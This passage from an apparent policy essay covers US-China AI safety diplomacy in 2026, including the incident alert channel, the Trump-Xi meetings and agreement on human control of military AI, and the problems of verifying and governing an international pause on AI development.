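Chinese specialists have been more open to cooperation than the ministry's reply suggests, though on a small scale. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao thinks it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks on AI after May 2024. One Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She recommends technical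 exchanges on safety tests, exercises with simulated incidents and a way to communicate during real ones, partly because one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

### The autumn talks

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks excluded chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi visited Washington that week, and the governments announced an incident channel and another round of talks in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

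The U.S. and Chinese announcements used different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using "SI" (super intelligence), the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese government using "AI".

The channel could serve the same purpose as the conference call on which CME was told to stop futures trading in March 2020. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

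Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, though Xinhua's account does not mention this. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

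The talks produced a channel for warnings and, by Bessent's account, a principle about military AI, but no count of chips, right of inspection or limit on development. The American president was the one who rejected global rules, the reverse of what many Americans expect. Xi's words committed China to very little, but they would make it somewhat harder for Beijing to refuse to discuss the subject. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

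Some analysts think the dialogue should not attempt more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating it like an arms control negotiation. It cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, and Paul Triolo, an industry analyst. McGuire hopes for constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, while Triolo has in mind a mechanism for managing crises. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action" together is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

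### Whether it is already too late

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks the world has lost the political capacity to stop AI development. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, he argues that a pause requires each country to give up an advantage while trusting the other to do the same, and fails as soon as one suspects the other. He would rely on limits that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, and gives two examples: human control over lethal force and crisis communication between major powers. These are the two subjects on which Trump and Xi reportedly agreed, so his view of what is politically possible has held up well so far.

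His argument about suspicion is weaker. In the stag hunt above, a government with no inspectors should keep holding back until it thinks the rival is more likely than not to cheat. With good inspectors, it could keep holding back despite far more doubt about the rival.

Amir also points out that within a year of the United States restricting chip sales, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. That is good evidence that one country can't stop another by denying it supplies, but weaker evidence that an agreement both want would fail. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is still "probably many years behind", though he has a political interest in believing that the controls work.

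Amir has a stronger point when he says that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. Satellites can spot the large data centres that frontier training needs, but they can't detect a better training method, which may take only a few talented people and a modest number of chips to develop. Suppose a secret project has 1% of the compute of a leading training run, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months. The project could match that run in about four and a half years. If the pause slowed research enough to double the halving time, it would take almost nine.

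Inspectors could look for hidden research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and noticing when prominent researchers stop publishing or disappear from their jobs. None of this would be reliable in a country that punishes informers. An international pause might therefore hold for several years with good verification of chips alone, but a pause of decades would also need control over research, which is far more intrusive.

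### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith's greatest concern about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power. Even a body that could only forbid dangerous training would be powerful. If it also had to permit safety research and approve each new step, it would decide who could build the strongest AI systems, and governments might be tempted to combine all the work into one project under its control. He doubts that a body with the powers of a world government would be desirable, even if it made AI safer.

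A weaker body that can inspect but not enforce might be enough. IAEA inspectors can't force a country to comply, but they report to a board of governments that can refer violations to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate could likewise count chips, visit data centres and publish its findings, while each country kept sole control over shutting down its own computers. The threat that other countries would resume development would then enforce the pause. But a disputed report could end the pause, so members would have to agree in advance how much evidence would justify resuming.

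It is harder to avoid letting the body decide when to restart. If every member had to agree, one could prolong the pause for its own advantage, and if a majority could decide, the countries furthest behind might keep voting to wait. A deal between the United States and China would avoid both problems by leaving the choice to two governments, but the rest of the world would bear the same risk of extinction without a vote.
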